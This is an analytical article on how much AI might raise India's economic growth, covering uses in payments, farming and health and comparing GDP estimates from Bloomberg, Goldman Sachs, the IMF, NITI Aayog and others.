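India has some unusual advantages. Mobile data is cheap, and Policy Circle puts the number of active internet users at about 958 million. The World Bank counts India among the ten emerging markets best prepared for AI, according to Business Standard's *India among top 10 emerging markets in AI readiness* (2026). The World Bank's reasons include India's technical workforce and its digital public infrastructure, the shared systems on which banks and other companies can build services.

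The best known of these is the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which lets people pay each other by phone even if they use different banks and apps. Because the system is shared, a company with a new AI service can connect to it without negotiating with each bank. Payments by phone also leave records, and a lender can use AI to judge from them whether a shopkeeper is likely to repay a loan, even if she has never borrowed from a bank. The loan could then pay for the computer or software she lacks. The World Development Report describes Indian lenders who reached more borrowers by scoring them on their digital presence.

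Falling prices will also help AI spread. According to the World Development Report, a model roughly as capable as the first ChatGPT needed 540 billion parameters in 2022 but only 3.8 billion by 2024, which is small enough to run on a phone or laptop without an internet connection. Over the same period, the price of a given amount of output from a model that capable fell from about $20 to a few cents. For simple tasks, the price of AI is therefore becoming a weak reason for Indian firms not to use it, although the cost of reorganising work has not fallen nearly as fast.

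India's IT firms have long experience of that reorganising, as Orlik noted, but they gained most of it working for foreign companies, which pay more than a typical Indian manufacturer can. If AI leaves these firms with spare engineers and falling prices abroad, they may find Indian customers more attractive, which could speed up adoption at home. However, a family-owned factory with handwritten stock records would be a very different client from an American bank.

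Some of the most encouraging results come from farming and health, which the World Bank's survey of firms leaves out. IANS, citing the World Development Report, says small farmers in the state of Telangana who received AI weather forecasts changed their plans in response to the risks. Some spent up to a third more on their farms, while others saved as much as $560. That is a lot for a small farmer, but both figures are maximums, and the average may be much lower.

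In Odisha, a phone advice service called Ama Krushi, which now includes AI, grew from about three million farmers in 2022 to more than seven million. A 2025 evaluation found that it increased harvests and reduced severe crop losses, with benefits worth 9 to 15 times the cost. The ratio can be this high because phone advice costs so little. If the service cost $2 per farmer a year (an invented figure), a 15-to-1 return for seven million farmers would be worth $210 million. That would be an excellent use of public money, but at about 0.005% of India's GDP, it would be too small to notice in the growth rate.

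Kisan e-Mitra, a government chatbot for farmers' complaints, works in 11 Indian languages. It handled about 2.7 million queries in 186 days, nearly seven times what staff could have processed by hand. This shows how quickly a public service can expand with AI, though the number of queries doesn't measure how many problems the chatbot solved.

In health, a phone app called Cough Against TB screens people for tuberculosis by the sound of their cough, and it works offline. According to the World Development Report, it flagged nine out of ten people who had the disease for a confirmatory test. Its usefulness also depends on how many healthy people it flags, since they need the test too. In Maharashtra, a government assessment found that AI was cheaper and more accurate than radiologists at finding tuberculosis in X-rays. Tamil Nadu has introduced large-scale AI screening for diabetic eye disease.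 When an earlier tool for that disease was used outside the laboratory, it rejected more than a fifth of the images nurses took because the clinic's lighting differed from that in its training data.

These health projects can spread quickly because India has too few specialists. A village clinic without a radiologist has no X-ray department to redesign, so it can add the AI to its current work. Many of the benefits, such as longer lives, will barely raise measured GDP, and those that do raise it, such as fewer workdays lost to illness, may take years to appear.

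### Does organisational change set the pace?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make a general argument for expecting AI's effects to arrive gradually. They accept that AI will transform society and that its abilities will keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. For example, a better model can assess an insurance claim more accurately, but the insurer still has to decide whether to let it pay claims.

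American firms are more than six times as likely as Indian firms to pay for AI. The models' abilities can't explain this gap, because firms in both countries can use many of the same models. Differences in the kind of work people do explain only part of such gaps. In April 2025, an internet user in a high-income country was 36 times as likely to use ChatGPT as one in a low-income country, although jobs in the richer countries were only about three times as exposed to AI. Income, skills and management presumably account for much of the rest.

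The best reply is that AI can reduce how much firms need to reorganise. The World Development Report notes that companies built around AI from the start avoid the cost of refitting old processes. A new insurer could open with an AI claims agent and a small staff, then take customers from older rivals that are still scanning their files. AI can also do some of the refitting. Much of the work in the insurance example is reading documents, writing software to connect two systems and testing the result, and the agents of late 2026 are good at all three. If they cut the two-year project to six months, better models would have sped up adoption directly.

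This reply is strong for software, online retail and professional services, where a new company can start with a few people and laptops. It is weaker for insurance, where a newcomer needs a licence, capital and customers who trust it to pay, and weaker still for a steelworks or a hospital. Three to five years is therefore a reasonable guess for India's offices and larger firms, though some could move faster. Most farms and informal businesses will probably take longer to see large gains. The share of firms that pay for AI or use agents should be an earlier sign of faster growth than the share that have tried a chatbot.

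## How large is the estimate, and how does it compare with others?

If India's GDP grows by 6.5% a year, every 100 rupees of output becomes 188 rupees after ten years, adjusted for inflation. With an extra 0.4 points a year it becomes 195 rupees, and with an extra 0.9 points it becomes 204. GDP is then 3.8% or 8.8% higher than it would have been without AI. The general formula is

*GDP with AI ÷ GDP without AI = ((1 + g + a) ÷ (1 + g))ⁿ*

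where *g* is growth without AI, *a* is the extra growth and *n* is the number of years. For the top of Bloomberg's range, this is (1.074 ÷ 1.065)¹⁰, or 1.088.

Mitra puts India's income per person at $2,580 in 2023 and its population growth at about 0.65% a year. On those figures, ten years of 6.5% growth would raise average income to about $4,500 in 2023 prices, and AI would add another $170 to $400. Most people would get less than that if the gains went mainly to business owners.

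The total depends heavily on how long the faster growth lasts.

| Years of faster growth | GDP gain from 0.4 points a year | GDP gain from 0.9 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.9% | 4.3% |
| 10 | 3.8% | 8.8% |
| 17 | 6.6% | 15.4% |

The last row shows the effect by 2047 if the gains start from 2030, roughly when Orlik expects them, and raise GDP growth in each of the next 17 years.

These figures are for a boost that arrives at full strength in its first year and comes on top of 6.5% growth. Raising the 6.5% to 7.2% makes little difference, as an extra 0.9 points a year for ten years still leaves GDP 8.7% higher. A slow start would reduce the gain much more. If the boost built up evenly from 0.09 points in the first year to 0.9 in the tenth, GDP would end up only 4.7% higher.

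Whether such gains are plausible depends partly on how much the most exposed industries would have to contribute. Equirus Economics puts finance, IT and professional services at about 23% of India's gross value added (GDP before taxes and subsidies on products), according to Prokerala's *AI-driven adoption to support India's GDP growth through services sector* (2026). If the whole gain came from those industries, their output after ten years would have to be about 17% higher than otherwise for the bottom of Bloomberg's range, and 38% higher for the top. The 17% looks achievable, but 38% would be hard for three industries to reach, so the top of the range probably also needs large gains in places like hospitals, schools and shops.

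The International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated in *Business Growth and Innovation Can Boost India's Productivity* (2026) that India could raise its productivity growth by almost 0.6 percentage points if its innovation matched that of the top tenth of emerging markets. Bloomberg's estimate for AI is therefore about as large as the gain from a very successful national effort on innovation.

### Growth effects and level effects

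Business Standard reported that the trade agreements could raise India's GDP by up to 2.1% by 2035. Growth would return to its usual rate once companies had adjusted to the new tariffs, but GDP would stay higher. Averaged over the nine years from 2026, the gain is up to about 0.2 percentage points a year, or about half the lowest figure for AI.

Press accounts present the AI estimate as an increase in the growth rate, which keeps adding to GDP for as long as it lasts. The trade deals, however, start adding to GDP earlier. If AI's contribution begins in 2030, it will have raised GDP by only 1.9% to 4.3% by 2035. At the bottom of the range, AI's effect on GDP would not exceed that of the trade deals until 2036.

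If the extra growth stops once companies have adopted the technology, AI's contribution may also be a level effect, though a larger and slower one. If that happened after ten years, GDP in 2047 would be 3.8% or 8.8% higher, instead of 6.6% or 15.4%. The higher pair of figures requires AI to keep improving or to speed up research. That is quite possible given the recent pace of progress, but it is an additional assumption.

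### Would AI make India a developed economy by 2047?

IANS reported Bloomberg's view that AI would help India become a developed economy by 2047. Economists have no agreed definition of a developed economy, so they usually judge the goal by the World Bank's threshold for a high-income country, about $14,000 of income per person in 2023.

According to the World Bank's *India* (2025), the country needs average growth of 7.8% a year for 22 years to become high-income by 2047. It averaged 6.3% between 2000 and 2024. Mitra calculated almost the same requirement. Going from $2,580 to $14,005 per person in 24 years takes growth of 7.3% a year, and with population growth, total GDP would have to grow about 7.95% a year.

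Adding 0.9 points to 6.5% gives 7.4%, which is still too slow to meet the World Bank's target on time, and the extra growth would not begin for several years. At a constant 6.5%, India's economy would reach the size the target implies in about 2051. An extra 0.4 points a year from 2030 would bring that forward to about 2050, and an extra 0.9 points to about 2049. For India to meet the target on time from a 6.5% baseline, AI would have to add about 1.7 points a year from 2030, almost twice the top of Bloomberg's range.

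The answer changes if India can grow faster without AI. The World Bank (2026) put average growth over the previous three financial years at 7.2%, and in October it forecast 7.1% for the year to March 2027 and 7.2% for the year after, Free Press Journal reported. If India kept up 7.2% until 2047, it would need only about 0.8 points a year from AI to reach the target. It would then get there on time at the top of Bloomberg's range and less than a year late at the bottom.

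Keeping up 7.2% growth for two decades would be difficult, because countries usually slow down as they get richer. The World Bank's *A window of opportunity*, a blog post on trade, puts India's average growth over the last 25 years at 6.6%. The World Bank's path to 7.8% requires investment to rise from 33.5% to 40% of GDP by 2035, and the share of people working or looking for work to rise from 56.4% to above 65%. AI could make it harder to raise that share if the workers it replaces stop looking for jobs. Bloomberg fairly describes AI as providing momentum, but most of the acceleration would have to come from other sources.

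### Other estimates for India

Other organisations have published their estimates in different units. Business Today's *AI could boost India's productivity more than it cuts jobs* (2026) summarises a July 2026 Goldman Sachs report, which gives its estimate in percentage points of productivity growth. The IMF's *A Global Vision for Indian AI* (2026) uses percentage points of world GDP growth. NITI Aayog's *AI for Viksit Bharat*, which the government think tank wrote with the consultancy McKinsey, uses dollars of GDP in 2035. Outlook Business' *AI Could Boost India's GDP by 1.3%* reports an estimate from Acuité, an Indian credit rating agency, as a percentage of GDP. The table converts them all to percentage points of growth a year.

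| Author and funder | Published figure | Points a year | Period | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Economics, own research | 0.4–0.9 points of GDP growth | 0.4–0.9 | Not reported | Looks at tasks; formula not reported |
| Goldman Sachs, own research | 0.4 points of labour productivity growth, range 0.1–0.8 | 0.4 (0.1–0.8) | Ten years | Share of non-farm tasks AI can do |
| IMF, own research | Up to 0.8 points of world GDP growth | Up to 0.8 | Not stated | Not given for India |
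| NITI Aayog (Indian government) with McKinsey, AI adoption only | $500–600 billion | 0.7–0.8 | To 2035 | 2,100 work activities in 16 sectors |
| The same, with AI in research added | $780 billion–$1.07 trillion | 1.1–1.5 | To 2035 | As above, plus new products |
| Mitra, with support from the Bank of Italy | Enough to close a gap of 1.45 points | 1.45 | 2023–2047 | Draws on two older studies |
| Acuité, own research | 1.3% of GDP | 0.1, or 1.3 if it meant points | To 2035 | Not reported |

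Goldman's full range is 0.1 to 0.8 points, as Business Today and HRKatha, a human resources magazine, both report. NewKerala's *AI to Benefit 48% of India's Non-Agricultural Workforce* (2026), which carries an IANS story, gives 0.4 to 0.8 in its summary because IANS left out the low case. In the story, 0.4 is Goldman's baseline and 0.8 is the result if AI improves faster than expected.

The IMF's figure for India comes from a remark by its managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. She said AI could raise world growth by 0.8 percentage points and added, "This is the magnitude that we see for India", according to ThePrint's *AI can lift global growth, help India achieve Viksit Bharat goal* (2026). She said this would make the 2047 goal achievable. On the World Bank's numbers, that is right if India can grow at about 7.2% without AI, but not if it can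 grow at only 6.5%.

### Why the figures differ

The biggest differences come from mixing up yearly gains with totals. Acuité's 1.3% of GDP by 2035 is worth about 0.1 points a year if it is a total. But Mitra quotes a 2017 estimate by the consultancy Accenture that AI could raise India's annual growth by 1.3 percentage points by 2035. Since the number and date match, Acuité may have been repeating Accenture's figure without saying it was a yearly gain, which would make the estimate about ten times larger.

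Accenture's estimate also has AI adding 15% to the economy, which averages only about 0.8 points a year over the 18 years from 2017 to 2035. Its figure of 1.3 points may therefore be AI's boost to annual growth by 2035, after a slower start.

Business Today created a similar ambiguity in August, when it wrote that AI could add 0.4 percentage points to India's productivity "over a 10-year period". A reader could easily take this as the total for the decade, but Goldman meant 0.4 points a year, or ten times as much over the decade.

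Dollar totals can be even harder to interpret. Ayre Think Tank estimated that AI could add $79 billion to India's economy over the next decade, according to Prokerala's *AI could add $79 billion to India's economy in a decade*. That would add about 0.1 percentage points a year to growth if it means GDP is $79 billion higher in the tenth year, but only about 0.02 points if it is the sum of ten years' extra output.

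Accounts of NITI Aayog's estimate attribute very different gains to AI. The think tank put India's current growth rate at 5.7% and compared GDP in 2035 at that rate with GDP at the 8% the government wants. The gap is $1.7 trillion. NITI Aayog expected wider use of AI in industry to close 30–35% of it, or $500–600 billion. Outlook Business' *NITI Aayog's 'AI for Viksit Bharat' Report Says AI could add $1Trn* added the gains from using AI in research, for a total of about $1 trillion. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI May Add $1.7 Trillion to India’s Economy by 2035* reported on a later government note that attributed up to $1.7 trillion to AI. That is the whole gap, equal to 2.3 percentage points of growth a year, and it includes the part that NITI Aayog expected India to close by other means.

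Much of the difference between the think tank's two figures comes from new products. The $500–600 billion comes from doing existing work more efficiently. Using AI in research could also lead to new medicines and software-assisted vehicles, which would raise the boost to growth from 0.7–0.8 points a year to 1.1–1.5. Acemoglu's formula leaves out such products, and the accounts of Bloomberg's estimate mention only productivity gains. If Bloomberg's economists also left out new products, their range could be too low.

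Productivity and GDP are also different measures. Goldman's 0.4 points of labour productivity growth becomes 0.4 points of GDP growth only if the number of people working stays the same. In its model for NITI Aayog, McKinsey assumes that everyone AI displaces finds other work in the same sector. If AI took over the work of 10 out of every 100 bank employees, those 10 would move to other jobs in finance and produce as much as before or up to 20% less, so the sector's output would rise by 8–10%. In India, where most of the alternatives are informal jobs, this assumption probably makes the estimate too high.

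Mitra was more worried about displaced workers, and warned that they would spend less, which could lead companies to cut production and eliminate more jobs. Mitra still concluded that AI could close the whole 1.45-point gap between India's growth and the growth it needs, but the two studies behind this conclusion don't support it. Accenture's 1.3 points would not close the gap even if AI added that much every year, and Mitra acknowledged that the basis for the figure was unclear.

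The other study, published by ICRIER in 2020, used data on 1,553 Indian companies from before 2018. It measured "AI intensity" as spending on software divided by sales, and concluded that raising this ratio by one would increase GDP by 2.5%. A company that spends 2% of its sales on software would have to spend 102%. The arithmetic is also doubtful because, as Mitra reports it, the 2.5% comes from halving a 0.05% rise in TFP growth, which should give 0.025%. Even if the 2.5% is right, it is a one-off gain worth about 0.1 points a year between 2023 and 2047. The 1.45 points are better read as the amount India needs than as an estimate of AI's likely contribution.

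Some figures are best cases rather than forecasts. The IMF's 0.8 is a maximum. NITI Aayog's $500–600 billion depends on companies adopting AI faster, although the think tank acknowledges that Indian adoption has been slow.

Companies with a commercial interest in AI also tend to publish potential gains. *AI adoption could add up to $84 billion annually to India’s GDP* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) reports an estimate of $28–84 billion a year from Cognizant, an IT services company that earns money by installing AI. *India’s AI Opportunity*, by Public First, a consultancy that does research for paying clients, puts the gain at $250 billion, or 7% of gross value added, but gives no date. Cognizant also calculated a ceiling of $830 billion, about ten times the top of its realistic range, by assuming that every worker uses AI and every gain reaches GDP. It said this was not a forecast, and its own survey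 casts doubt on the second assumption. In that survey, 97% of Indian employees reported being more productive with AI, but 91% of business leaders had seen no effect on revenue.

The estimates also differ in whom they cover. EY's *AIdea report 2025* estimates a productivity gain of 2.61% by 2030, or about half a percentage point a year, for 38 million employees, a small part of India's workforce. That rate is close to Bloomberg's range, but Bloomberg's estimate is for growth in the whole economy.

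### Which estimates are comparable with Bloomberg's?

Goldman's estimate is the closest match. It also gives an annual gain for India, it came out less than three months earlier, and its economists also started from tasks. Bloomberg's lowest figure, 0.4 percentage points, is the same as Goldman's baseline, and its highest, 0.9, is slightly above Goldman's best case. Bloomberg is more optimistic mainly because it has no scenario as low as Goldman's 0.1.

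Leaving out such a scenario is reasonable if the only uncertainty is what AI can do. Business Today linked Goldman's range to how well AI handles complex tasks, and by late 2026 the best models could already do many of them. But slow adoption could keep the gain near 0.1 for years, however good the models are. HRKatha reported that Goldman's range depends on adoption as well as technology.

Goldman has also lowered its estimate for India. In 2023 it put the gain at 0.7 points a year, according to Business Standard's editorial *Technology transformation*, which called this low by international standards. Its baseline is now 0.4, even though AI has improved greatly since then. The 0.3-point cut is more than half the width of Bloomberg's range. Still, 0.4 points is a good result for India by the standard of an earlier global forecast, Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027*. In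 that forecast, the bank's economists expected AI to add 0.4 points to American growth by 2034 and 0.2 points in the more advanced emerging markets.

NITI Aayog's estimate of 0.7–0.8 points from wider AI adoption can be compared with the top of Bloomberg's range, because both depend on workers staying in productive jobs. The match is not exact, since McKinsey's model also counts robots. NITI Aayog's larger figure, which includes research, covers more than Bloomberg's appears to.

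Georgieva's figure of 0.8 is also in percentage points a year for India, but she gave no calculation for India, so it shows little more than that the IMF's leadership finds a gain of that size believable. Among reasonably comparable estimates, 0.4 is a typical central figure and 0.9 is at the optimistic end.
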